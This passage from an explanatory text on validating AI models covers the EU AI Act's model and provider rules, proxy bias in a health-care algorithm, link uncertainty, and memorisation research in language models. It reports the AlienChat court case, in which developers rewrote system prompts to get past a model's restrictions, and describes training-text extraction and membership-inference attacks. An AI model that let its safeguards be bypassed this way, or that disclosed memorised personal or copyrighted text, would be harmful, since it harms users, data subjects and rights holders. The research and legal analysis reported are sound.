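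There is also disagreement about whether a model can be a system. Sharkey and colleagues (2024), whom Sun and colleagues cite, hold that it can, if the system has no other parameters. Sun and colleagues reply that a model in isolation has no exchange with an environment. A file of weights on a disk receives no input and affects nobody. Someone has to run it in software that passes text in and out, and the dispute is over whether such minimal software counts as an addition to the model. For a validator it should count, because even a test of a "bare" model needs software that supplies a prompt and a temperature, and two laboratories that choose these differently can get different scores from the same weights.

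### When a modified model gets a new provider

Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act supports Sun and colleagues' position. It describes models as essential components of AI systems that "do not constitute AI systems on their own", because a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Article 53 sets out the duties of providers of general-purpose models, and Article 16 sets out those of providers of high-risk systems. Sun and colleagues argue that a company can't avoid the duties of a model provider by adding filters to its model before selling it.

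Responsibility can also pass to a company that changes someone else's product. Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. For general-purpose models, this has to be inferred from two passages. Under Recital 97, a company can modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, and under Article 3(3), anyone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market is a provider. Neither passage specifies how much modification is enough to create a new model.

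Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, anyone who modifies a model may become a provider if they make a "significant change" to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission will assess this case by case, but will generally presume such a change if the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission expected few current modifications to reach that level. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the EU's AI Office bases its enforcement on them (CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*).

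Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. If the assistant's original model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and doesn't count as posing systemic risk, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the lender then uses 10²⁰ FLOP to train an adapter, that is one sixty-thousandth of the original compute and far below the threshold.

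If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. For the lender this would be about 3.3 × 10²², sixty times lower than the threshold based on the true figure, which would make the test much stricter.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier that does become a provider needs to cover only the modification in its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data, unless the model poses systemic risk, in which case all the systemic-risk duties apply. The one-third figure was still in the overview in August 2026, but anyone relying on it should check for a later revision, since the Commission can change guidelines without amending the Act.

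Compute is only a proxy for how much the model's behaviour has changed, and Sun and colleagues doubt that it is a good one. They point out that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, while a large update may change its behaviour less. The threshold is also meant for allocating legal duties, so although the lender's adapter falls far below it, a validator should still treat the adapted model as a new one and test it again.

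### The AlienChat case

A developer can also change a product's behaviour without using any training compute. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted the two people behind AlienChat, a companion chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months.

The court found that they had connected the app to a foreign language model, then written and revised system prompts to get past the model's restrictions. They also promoted the app with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for the characters' authors, according to *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), a report in the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报). About 24,000 people paid for the app. Examiners sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and judged 3,618 (29%) obscene. The obscene chats came from 141 of those users.

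The defence argued that the language model could already produce such text, that the app merely exposed this ability, and that the prompts were meant to make the characters livelier and more human. The court disagreed, holding that the developers had designed and "optimised" the app to keep producing obscene content and had substantive control over the output, as etnet's *內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* (2026) reported from Hong Kong.

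Sun and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that their definitions would lead to the same result, because the developers changed parts of the system and left the model alone. The component test shows where the developers made the change, but it doesn't show how much of the output resulted from it, and the model had to be capable of producing the text. Someone could get better evidence by sending the same user messages to the same weights with and without AlienChat's system prompt, and counting the obscene replies in each condition. If the rates were similar, the defence would have a much stronger case.

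The defendants appealed, and the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned the first hearing in January 2026 to consider whether experts should explain the technology. It ruled on 3 December 2026. The court kept the sentences the same but changed the offence to producing *and disseminating* obscene materials for profit, according to 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, a Beijing News report based on information from a defendant's family. The change is surprising because the lower court had accepted that private chats between a user and a chatbot lacked the usual features of dissemination. Neither newspaper gives the appeal court's reasons, so the ruling can't yet be cited as approving the lower court's reasoning about system prompts.

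Another Chinese case shows how loosely people use the word "training". A court in Yuyao convicted six people over a service that generated obscene images. In the Legal Daily (法治日报) report *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), the judge said that the model was not in itself a criminal tool, but that the defendants had "trained" it into one by rewriting system prompts and using other technical means. Rewriting a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so unless one of the other means did, the defendants changed only the system around the model.

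Chinese courts now have guidance for civil disputes that depends less on these labels. The Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes in September 2026, and Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) describes how the opinions divide responsibility among developers, providers and users. Courts are to consider what each party did, including the measures it took and the profits it made. A developer that denies infringement must disclose the source of its training data and produce records of the training process.

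## What real system the model represents

Once a validator knows which part of a product is the model, the next job is to write down what it represents. The invented lender's formula for predicting default came from records of people who got loans in the past, but the lender wants to know whether a new applicant would fail to repay. A good result on held-back loans doesn't show that the formula works for new applicants, because those loans come from the same records.

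The *target* is the real quantity or process of interest, here whether an applicant would fail to repay as agreed if the lender granted the loan. The *proxy* is whatever somebody recorded in its place, which might be a default flag that the lender's software sets when a payment is 90 days late at any time in the first two years. The *sample* is the set of cases with records, here 10,000 past loans. The *function* is the formula that training fitted to those records.

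The proxy, the sample and the function can each fail separately. The proxy is wrong about a borrower who pays for two years and then stops. The sample contains only people whom the lender accepted. If loan officers used to refuse anyone with two or more missed payments, the records hold hardly any such borrowers. The formula still gives an applicant with a debt share of 30% and two missed payments a 0.5 chance of default, but that number is extrapolated from borrowers who missed one payment or none. The function multiplies the odds of default by 2.5 for each missed payment, whatever the borrower's debts, so it is wrong if a missed payment is a worse sign in someone with heavy debts.

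Engineers often call the column of recorded outcomes "the target" or "ground truth", which hides the difference between target and proxy. ISO/IEC define ground truth as the value of the target variable for a particular item of labelled input data, and note that the term doesn't imply that the labelled data consistently match the real-world value. So if a vendor reports 95% agreement with ground truth, that figure measures agreement with the labels, which may not match the real-world values.

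Test data can't reveal a faulty proxy if its labels were produced by the same process as the training labels. Say that 30 of every 100 borrowers get into difficulty, whether they applied at a branch or online. Branch staff grant half of their struggling customers a payment holiday, so the software records 15 defaults per 100 branch borrowers and 30 per 100 online borrowers. A model that uses the place of application as an input would learn to predict a default probability of 0.15 for branch borrowers and 0.30 for online borrowers. Both figures would match the test loans, even though the two groups are equally likely to get into difficulty.

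A model can fairly be called "a representation of a real system" only if the proxy is close to the target and the sample resembles the people the model will be used on. Otherwise, the lender's model is a representation of the lender's default records, which ISO/IEC's definition of a model also allows.

### Cost in place of illness

A well-known case of a misleading proxy comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments, and choose the patients with commercial software. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusual access to one widely used tool, including its inputs, scores and the quantity it predicted.

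One study examined a tool that scored primary-care patients at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool computed each score from the previous year's insurance claims, leaving out race. Its makers had trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for a care programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

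The model predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed more severe disease in Black patients at the same score.

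The model predicted cost as a proxy for illness, so even accurate predictions would understate how sick Black patients were. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

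To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three models of their own in the same way on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Among patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores, 14.1% were Black under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was only a little worse at identifying expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

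People often cite the study's larger estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate came from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used illness recorded during the year the tool was meant to predict. Those data aren't available when a model makes its prediction, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

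A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy, because someone who rarely sees a doctor receives fewer diagnoses. If poor access to care lowered Black patients' costs, it probably lowered their counts too, so the real gap in illness may be wider than the measured one. Illness is also a proxy, because the programmes should go to the patients they would help most, and health systems assume that these are the sickest.

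The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they built a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. It reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, though Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%. Both figures describe the new algorithm's scores, not the care patients later received.

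Later research has used the case as a test bed. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that, according to its developers, can pick the least biased of the same three labels from a sample of only 1,024 patients. Needing so few patients would make an early check easier, but the method can compare only labels that somebody has recorded. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the case to examine the choice of inputs, which matters because a variable can improve the prediction of the proxy while worsening the prediction of the target. For example, if patients who live far from a hospital use it less, adding distance would make the cost forecast more accurate but rank those patients even lower on the list.

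Fewer studies examine how healthcare algorithms affect racial and ethnic disparities among patients than how to reduce those disparities. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a systematic review, found 58 eligible studies among 11,500 citations, of which 41 dealt only with ways to reduce disparities and 14 only with the algorithms' effect on them.

### Representation by parts and as a whole

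Even with a good proxy, it isn't obvious which part of a model represents the phenomenon. In the equation for a falling stone, t stands for time and g for the acceleration due to gravity. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) calls a model "elementwise representational" if every variable, relation and parameter in it stands for something in the phenomenon.

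In one example, an imaginary researcher named Laura uses real data from Portuguese schools, which mark from 0 to 20, to study how language skills relate to mathematical ones. She uses grades as proxies for both. Her first model predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with the average grade in Portuguese, plus 0.77 for each point above that average. Both numbers are easy to interpret, provided that the relationship is close to a straight line.

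Laura then trains a three-layer neural network on all the students' recorded attributes, such as age and parents' education. The mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so a typical error shrinks from four grade points to about three. (Some of the gain may come from the extra inputs rather than the network's form.) But she can no longer interpret the parameters one at a time, because a large weight in the first layer may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on the other weights.

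Some researchers hope to find a meaning for individual elements of a network. Freiesleben and colleagues think this is hopeless for ordinary networks, which they argue represent a phenomenon only as a whole. They describe a single unit in an image classifier that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Meaningful patterns could still be spread across many units, and experiments on internal world models look for these. The lender's formula is also learned, yet anyone can interpret its three parameters, so whether a model's elements have individual meanings doesn't depend only on whether the model was learned or written by hand.

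What the whole function represents depends on the loss. Freiesleben and colleagues use statistical decision theory to work out what the best possible model would predict under each common loss. Take 100 invented borrowers with identical debts and missed payments, of whom 29 default and cost the lender $5,000 each:

| What the model predicts, and the loss | What the best model represents | Prediction for these borrowers |
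|---|---|---|
| Money lost, squared error | The mean | $1,450 |
| Money lost, absolute error | The median | $0 |
| Default or not, counting mistakes | The most probable outcome | Repays |
| Default or not, log loss | The probability of default | 0.29 |

All four predictions are correct for the same 100 people. A validator who knows only that a model "predicts losses" can't tell whether a prediction of $0 means that the borrower is safe or that fewer than half of such borrowers default.

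Laura can still use the network to answer her original question by averaging its predictions for the students at each Portuguese grade. The result is fairly certain for grades between 8 and 17 and unreliable outside that range, where the data are sparse. It describes only an association, so she can't use it to determine whether teaching a student more Portuguese would improve their mathematics.

Studying a real phenomenon through a model requires realistic inputs. Auditors may feed a model impossible inputs to find faults in it, but Freiesleben and colleagues warn that the results describe the model and may not apply to the phenomenon. For example, if a lender's formula gives a strange answer for an applicant who missed 40 monthly payments in a year, the lender can learn about the formula from that answer but not about borrowers.

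Statisticians have argued for decades over how much this loss of readable parts matters. In 2001 Leo Breiman described two cultures in statistics. Statisticians in the first assume a form for the process that produced the data and estimate its parameters, while those in the second treat the process as unknown and judge a function by how well it predicts. As Freiesleben and colleagues report, Breiman argued that the first culture tends to fit overly simple models to complex phenomena and draw wrong conclusions from them. He gave a medical example in which analysing a predictive model after training led to more correct inferences than a conventional statistical model did.

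Breiman's criticism applies to the lender, which assumed an S-shaped curve and may read too much into the 0.9 it got. But the health-care tool shows a risk of the second culture. It predicted its label well in both groups, so checking its predictions against that label did not reveal that the label was a poor measure of illness.

### Evidence that links a model to its target

If accurate prediction isn't enough, people need other evidence that a model represents its target system. The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits what people can learn from a network more than the network's complexity does.

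The economist Thomas Schelling built a model of segregation simple enough to run with coins on a chequerboard. He placed two kinds of actors on a grid and moved any actor if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, which showed that mild preferences *could* segregate a city without institutional racism. Although the model was fully transparent, it didn't show that such preferences had segregated any real city. Limited evidence for that came only years later, from studies of where people choose to live.

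Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to melanoma, so the link between the model and the disease is strong, but only for skin like that in the training data, which is mostly white.

The second, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems. It was surprisingly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that routine check-ups include diabetes screening, so the frequency of those tests didn't distinguish the patients who would develop it. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which are a proxy for disease.

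The third network guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight person, it told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones shape both orientation and facial features. But they also noted that the network picked up grooming and the conventions of dating-profile pictures. These have nothing to do with hormones, so the link between the network's high accuracy and the proposed cause is very weak.

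The comparison makes a good case that opacity isn't the whole problem, but a weaker case that opacity hardly matters, because people often have to look inside a model, at least roughly, to discover that it relies on grooming. Sullivan accepts that some high-level knowledge of how a network works is necessary, and mentions maps that highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. Other philosophers object that her claim holds only for a weak sense of understanding. People can know that medical records predict schizophrenia without an explanation of the network, but they may well need one to understand why certain records predict it.

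The debate has since moved to what kind of model these networks are. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan stresses that they are driven by data rather than theory or hypothesis, so no theory links them to their targets in advance. In *Do ML models represent their targets?* she argues that they work like highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling their targets. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats them as phenomenological models, which reproduce observed regularities without describing what causes them. That seems to describe the lender's formula better, because it tracks how default varies with missed payments but leaves out causes such as lost jobs or divorces.

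The amount of evidence a model needs depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Sullivan's *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* argues that higher stakes raise the standard both for checking a model against the world and for making it transparent. A lender that uses a formula to decide which customers get a reminder letter can accept weaker evidence for it than a lender that uses it to refuse loans.

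### What a language model represents

Language models are the hardest case because it is unclear what real system they represent. Sun and colleagues think they are still called models largely because of their history. Researchers first proposed neural networks in 1943 as models of networks of brain cells, and the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current chatbots, came out of work on modelling language.

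A model that has only been pretrained clearly represents what people wrote, whether true or false. It is trained with log loss, so the best possible model would give each token the probability with which it follows the preceding text in the source of the training data. Sun and colleagues accordingly accept that the pretrained GPT-3 was a model of its text corpus. If a training document reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney", then "Sydney" is the correct label for that position, which ISO/IEC's note on ground truth allows.

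Sun and colleagues dropped "representation" from their definition because fine-tuning weakens that likeness. But they also write that if a fine-tuned GPT-3 is a model of anything, it is an imprecise model "of the perfect AI assistant". On this view, the model still represents something, but the target has changed from existing text to the answers people want.

The reply fits the four terms quite well. The target is a helpful answer, the proxy is a rater's choice between two answers, the sample is the set of prompts and raters, and the function is the tuned network. The usual gap between target and proxy also appears here, because a rater who doesn't know the lender's interest rates may prefer a fluent wrong answer to one that is correct but hesitant.

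The reply is weaker as a claim that the tuned model's probabilities represent people's preferences. In one standard method, developers reward the model for preferred answers and penalise it for departing from its earlier probabilities. Under the best solution, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

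Suppose a question has two possible answers. Before tuning, the model gives the blunt one a probability of 0.8 and the courteous one 0.2. Their rewards are 0 and 2, which on the usual scale means that about 88% of raters prefer the courteous answer. With β = 1, the tuned model gives the courteous answer a probability of 0.2 × e² / (0.2 × e² + 0.8), or 0.65. With β = 0.5, the probability is 0.93. Neither figure matches the 20% in the corpus or the 88% among raters, and developers can change the result by changing β, so the tuned probability isn't an estimate of how often anything happens.

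Sun and colleagues have good reason to keep representation out of the definition, since a tuned model may not represent any existing thing accurately. But the model still has a target, the standard it is meant to meet, which its developers should state. An architect's model also represents a building that doesn't exist, but somebody may later construct the building and compare the two, whereas nobody can collect records from a perfect assistant. The evidence therefore has to be whether the model's answers serve the people who will use them, so the intended use is part of the specification.

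### Writing the target down

A developer can write all this on one page, preferably before training starts. The example below covers the lending model, using the same invented details as before.

| Item | Entry for the lending model |
|---|---|
| Intended use | To help decide whether to grant a personal loan |
| Target | Whether the applicant would fail to repay as agreed if the lender granted the loan |
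| Proxy | A payment 90 days late in the first two years, as marked by the lender's software |
| Population | Everyone who will apply, students excluded until there are records of student loans |
| Sample | 10,000 past loans, all to people whom loan officers accepted |
| Function and loss | Logistic regression on debt share and missed payments, fitted with log loss, so the output is a probability |
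| Gaps between proxy and target | Late failures don't count, and payment holidays hide some borrowers in difficulty |
| Gaps between sample and population | Hardly any borrowers with two or more missed payments |
| Evidence for the link | A review of 200 loan files, to see whether the recorded outcome matches what happened to the borrower |

If the entries for target and proxy use the same words, the author probably hasn't distinguished between the two. A form for the health-care tool would have put the target, "need for extra care", directly above the proxy, "next year's medical costs", and a doctor reading it might have asked whether equally ill patients in every group spend the same amount.

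The form also needs a date, because an entry can become outdated while the model stays the same. If the lender's branches stopped granting payment holidays next year, recorded defaults would rise among branch customers without any change in the formula or the borrowers.

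## What training puts into the parameters

Training adjusts a model's parameters only to reduce the loss, whatever the developer wants the model to represent. A *learned pattern* is therefore any regularity in the training data that lowers the loss once the parameters reflect it. The pattern may not be causal, may stop holding over time, and may be one that nobody wanted the model to learn.

The invented lender's weight of 0.9 on missed payments is a pattern of this kind, since it helps predict default without describing a cause. If most of the old loans date from years of low interest rates, the weight also reflects those years and may be wrong once rates rise.

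Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, learned to reproduce watermarks, which its developers would have preferred to avoid. They took captioned pictures from the web, added random noise to a compressed version of each, and trained a network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it step by step. Many of the training pictures carried watermarks, including those of the picture agency Getty Images. Predicting a watermark lowered the loss just as predicting a face did, so some versions of the model put Getty's watermark on new pictures. The English High Court's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) cites an internal chat in which staff estimated that watermarked pictures made up "half the data".

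### Overfitting and memorisation

An extreme example of overfitting shows the gap between training and test error. Suppose 15% of borrowers default, and a model predicts each outcome by copying the most similar loan in its records. For a training loan, the most similar record is the loan itself, so the training error is zero. For a new applicant, the model has to copy another borrower's outcome. If the recorded facts had no bearing on default, the model would be wrong whenever exactly one of the two people defaulted, which happens 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of the time. Always predicting repayment would be wrong only 15% of the time.

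The lender's formula can't memorise its loans in this way because its parameters can't hold enough information. With 15% defaults, a list of 8,000 outcomes needs about 4,900 bits even after the best possible compression. (A bit is the information in the result of one fair coin toss.) The formula's three parameters, stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers, hold at most 96 bits.

A large network has far more room, and it can generalise and memorise at the same time. A technical primer that both sides accepted in the Getty case explains how. As with the lender's loans, the adjustments from single pictures partly cancel, and what many pictures share becomes a general pattern. But a picture pushes the weights the same way again and again if it occurs many times in the data or if the developers run it through training too often. The network may then use most of its weights for general patterns and some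 for individual pictures, especially those that have little in common with the rest.

The gap between training and test error is a poor way to detect memorisation. Suppose a language model has an average loss of 3 per token on new text and has memorised one training passage in 10,000, with zero loss on those passages. If it does no better on the other training passages than on new text, its average training loss is 2.9997, and a developer comparing the two losses would see almost no overfitting. Yet if the training text ran to 15 trillion tokens, as it did for one of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the model would have memorised 30 million passages of 50 tokens each.

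### Prompting a model with its own training text

A more direct test is to prompt the model with the beginning of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest. In the traditional version, the software always picks the most probable next token, and the passage counts as memorised if the continuation matches exactly. This yes-or-no result doesn't show how often the model would produce the text in ordinary use, when the software picks tokens partly at random.

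*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely a model is to reproduce a passage from a book exactly. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to each of the next 50 correct tokens. A model that gave every correct token 90% would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the product was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. One early Llama model scored 35% on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, so a user who entered the preceding 50 tokens could expect the exact text about once in three attempts.

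They repeated the calculation every ten characters through the full text of 200 books, for 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that developers had used as training data. Half of the 200 were a random sample. The rest included famous books and books by authors who were suing Meta, so the results can't be used to estimate a rate for books in general.

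The table shows how much of the text of two books falls within continuations that a model would produce with a probability of at least 1% or at least 50%. One of the books, *Sandman Slim*, is by an author in the case against Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% | Same book, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | Same book, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
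| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but an average would hide the exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of only about 0.6% across random passages from Books3, yet it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

Cooper and colleagues also generated the whole *Harry Potter* book. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had the software search for the most probable continuation, 50 tokens at a time, using only the model's own earlier output as the prompt. Their only other input was the next chapter's number, which they inserted at the ends of chapters because the model tended to stop there. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme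 case and don't expect the method to work for most books.

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4% and 6%. Size alone doesn't explain such results, and choices during training evidently matter, such as whether the developer removes duplicates from the data.

A low score can also mean that the prompt was too short. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A vendor who reports that a test found no memorised text should say how long the prompts were.

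Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) object to the whole method in *How much do language models memorize?*, arguing that producing a text doesn't prove that a model memorised it. A model may correctly complete a sum that wasn't in its training data, and people can get a model to output almost anything with a clever enough prompt.

Ordinary skill at predicting English doesn't produce 50 exact tokens of a new novel, at least in the test that Cooper and colleagues used. They also ran the test on text the Llama models could not have memorised, from four books published after the training data for Llama 3.1 ended. The only passages that passed the threshold were copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many other places. In one of these books, every other passage had a probability less than a trillionth of the threshold.

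### How many bits a parameter can hold

Morris and colleagues instead measure memorisation by compression. Recording an event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is the log loss in base 2. Suppose a reference model of the language in general gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 1/8. Recording the passage then takes 3 bits per token, or 150 in all. If the model under test gives the whole passage a probability of 0.1%, Cooper's threshold, recording it takes only about 10 bits. The model therefore holds about 140 bits about that passage. Both models would give the answer to a sum a high probability, so the difference would be close to zero.

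Researchers measured the most that a model can store by training small GPT-style networks on random tokens, which contain no general pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence 704. As the number of sequences grew, the number of bits stored in the model rose and then levelled off. A network with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Across all the networks, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

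At 3.6 bits each, 8 billion parameters would hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put the 15-trillion-token training text for such a model at around 7 terabytes. That looks too low, since it comes to less than half a byte per token, but it is still nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. The model therefore can't contain all its training text, though it could contain many passages from it. At 140 bits each, it would have room for about 200 million passages of 50 tokens, less than 0.1% of the text.

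Morris and colleagues measured the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter on networks with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to 8 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 400. They also point out that training may not find the best possible parameters, which makes their estimates lower bounds. An earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, based on stored facts, was around 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels that gave only about 0.78 bits per parameter for the family of networks it tested. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold about 0.8 gigabytes, still enough for some 45 million such passages.

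Useful models use some of their capacity for more than memorising passages. When Morris and colleagues switched from random tokens to real web text, the networks memorised individual samples until they reached capacity. Error on new text rose as the amount of data approached the network's capacity, then fell once the data exceeded it. Researchers call this *double descent*. One explanation is that when a network can no longer store samples separately, it has to use the same parameters for what they have in common.

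With enough data, the networks could complete training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that, with that much data, all the successful extractions came from generalisation. Their result differs from the *Harry Potter* one because they had carefully removed duplicates from their data, whereas famous books and quotations from them appear all over the web. Their finding applies to a typical passage that appears once, so anyone who wants to know whether a model has memorised a particular book, or text about a particular person, has to test for that.

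### Personal data in the parameters

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, covers personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside that definition. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such models do not always fall outside it, and that regulators must judge each model case by case.

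The Board reasons that training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the parameters as mathematical objects, which may retain the information in the original records even if they look nothing like them. Encoding doesn't change the legal position, because information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. Whether the model's output is accurate doesn't matter either. Models designed to supply personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never count as anonymous.

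Any other model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract personal data directly from the model, and that a user would obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, including their cost and the available technology. A model that anyone can download therefore needs tougher testing than one that only employees can access.

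The lender's three parameters would probably pass. In theory, someone with the records of 7,999 of the training loans could refit the formula with each possible outcome for the last loan and see which version matched the lender's parameters. But only the lender is likely to have those records, and it also has the record of the last loan.

A large language model is a harder case because the test protects every individual, while research results are often averages. One common attack, *membership inference*, guesses that a text was in the training data if the model's loss on it is unusually low. Morris and colleagues predict that this attack does no better than chance on an average sample once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on nearly 1,900. This is reassuring for someone whose name appears once on an obscure page, but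 it is little evidence about someone whose address appears on hundreds of pages, a case closer to that of *Harry Potter*.

Failing to extract a text from a model is also only limited evidence that the model retains nothing about it. In some experiments, Morris and colleagues could tell very reliably which texts had been in the training data even though they couldn't extract any of them. According to the EDPB, passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The EDPB would also like regulators to see, among other documents, an analysis of the ratio between training data and parameters. A company that can't support its claim that a model is anonymous may be breaching its duty to demonstrate compliance, whatever the model contains.

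### Song lyrics in Munich, pictures in London

Copyright law raises a version of the same question. Companies tend to say that their models contain only statistical patterns, while authors tend to say that the models contain copies. In November 2025, a German court and an English court reached opposite results within a week of each other.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and could output them almost word for word. GEMA said that simple queries were enough to produce them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). OpenAI replied that the models reflect statistical patterns and don't store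 specific texts.

The Munich court largely agreed with GEMA. According to Hogan Lovells, it held that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that storing them as probability values made no legal difference. CMS add that it was enough that a model could produce recognisable lyrics. The memorised tokens often had probabilities close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. If each token had a probability of 99%, a model would reproduce 50 tokens exactly about 60% of the time, far above the threshold in Cooper's experiments.

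OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. Accounts differ on why the court rejected this defence. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the exception covers preparing the training data but not training the model. Mondaq gives a narrower reason, that a memorised text remains in the finished model and serves no further mining. If Mondaq is right, a developer whose model memorised nothing might still be able to use the exception.

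Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court mistook an incidental effect of training for copying and so undermined the exception. OpenAI did gain little from storing nine songs, but the models reproduced the lyrics so readily that the objection is a better argument for widening the exception than for denying that the models held a copy.

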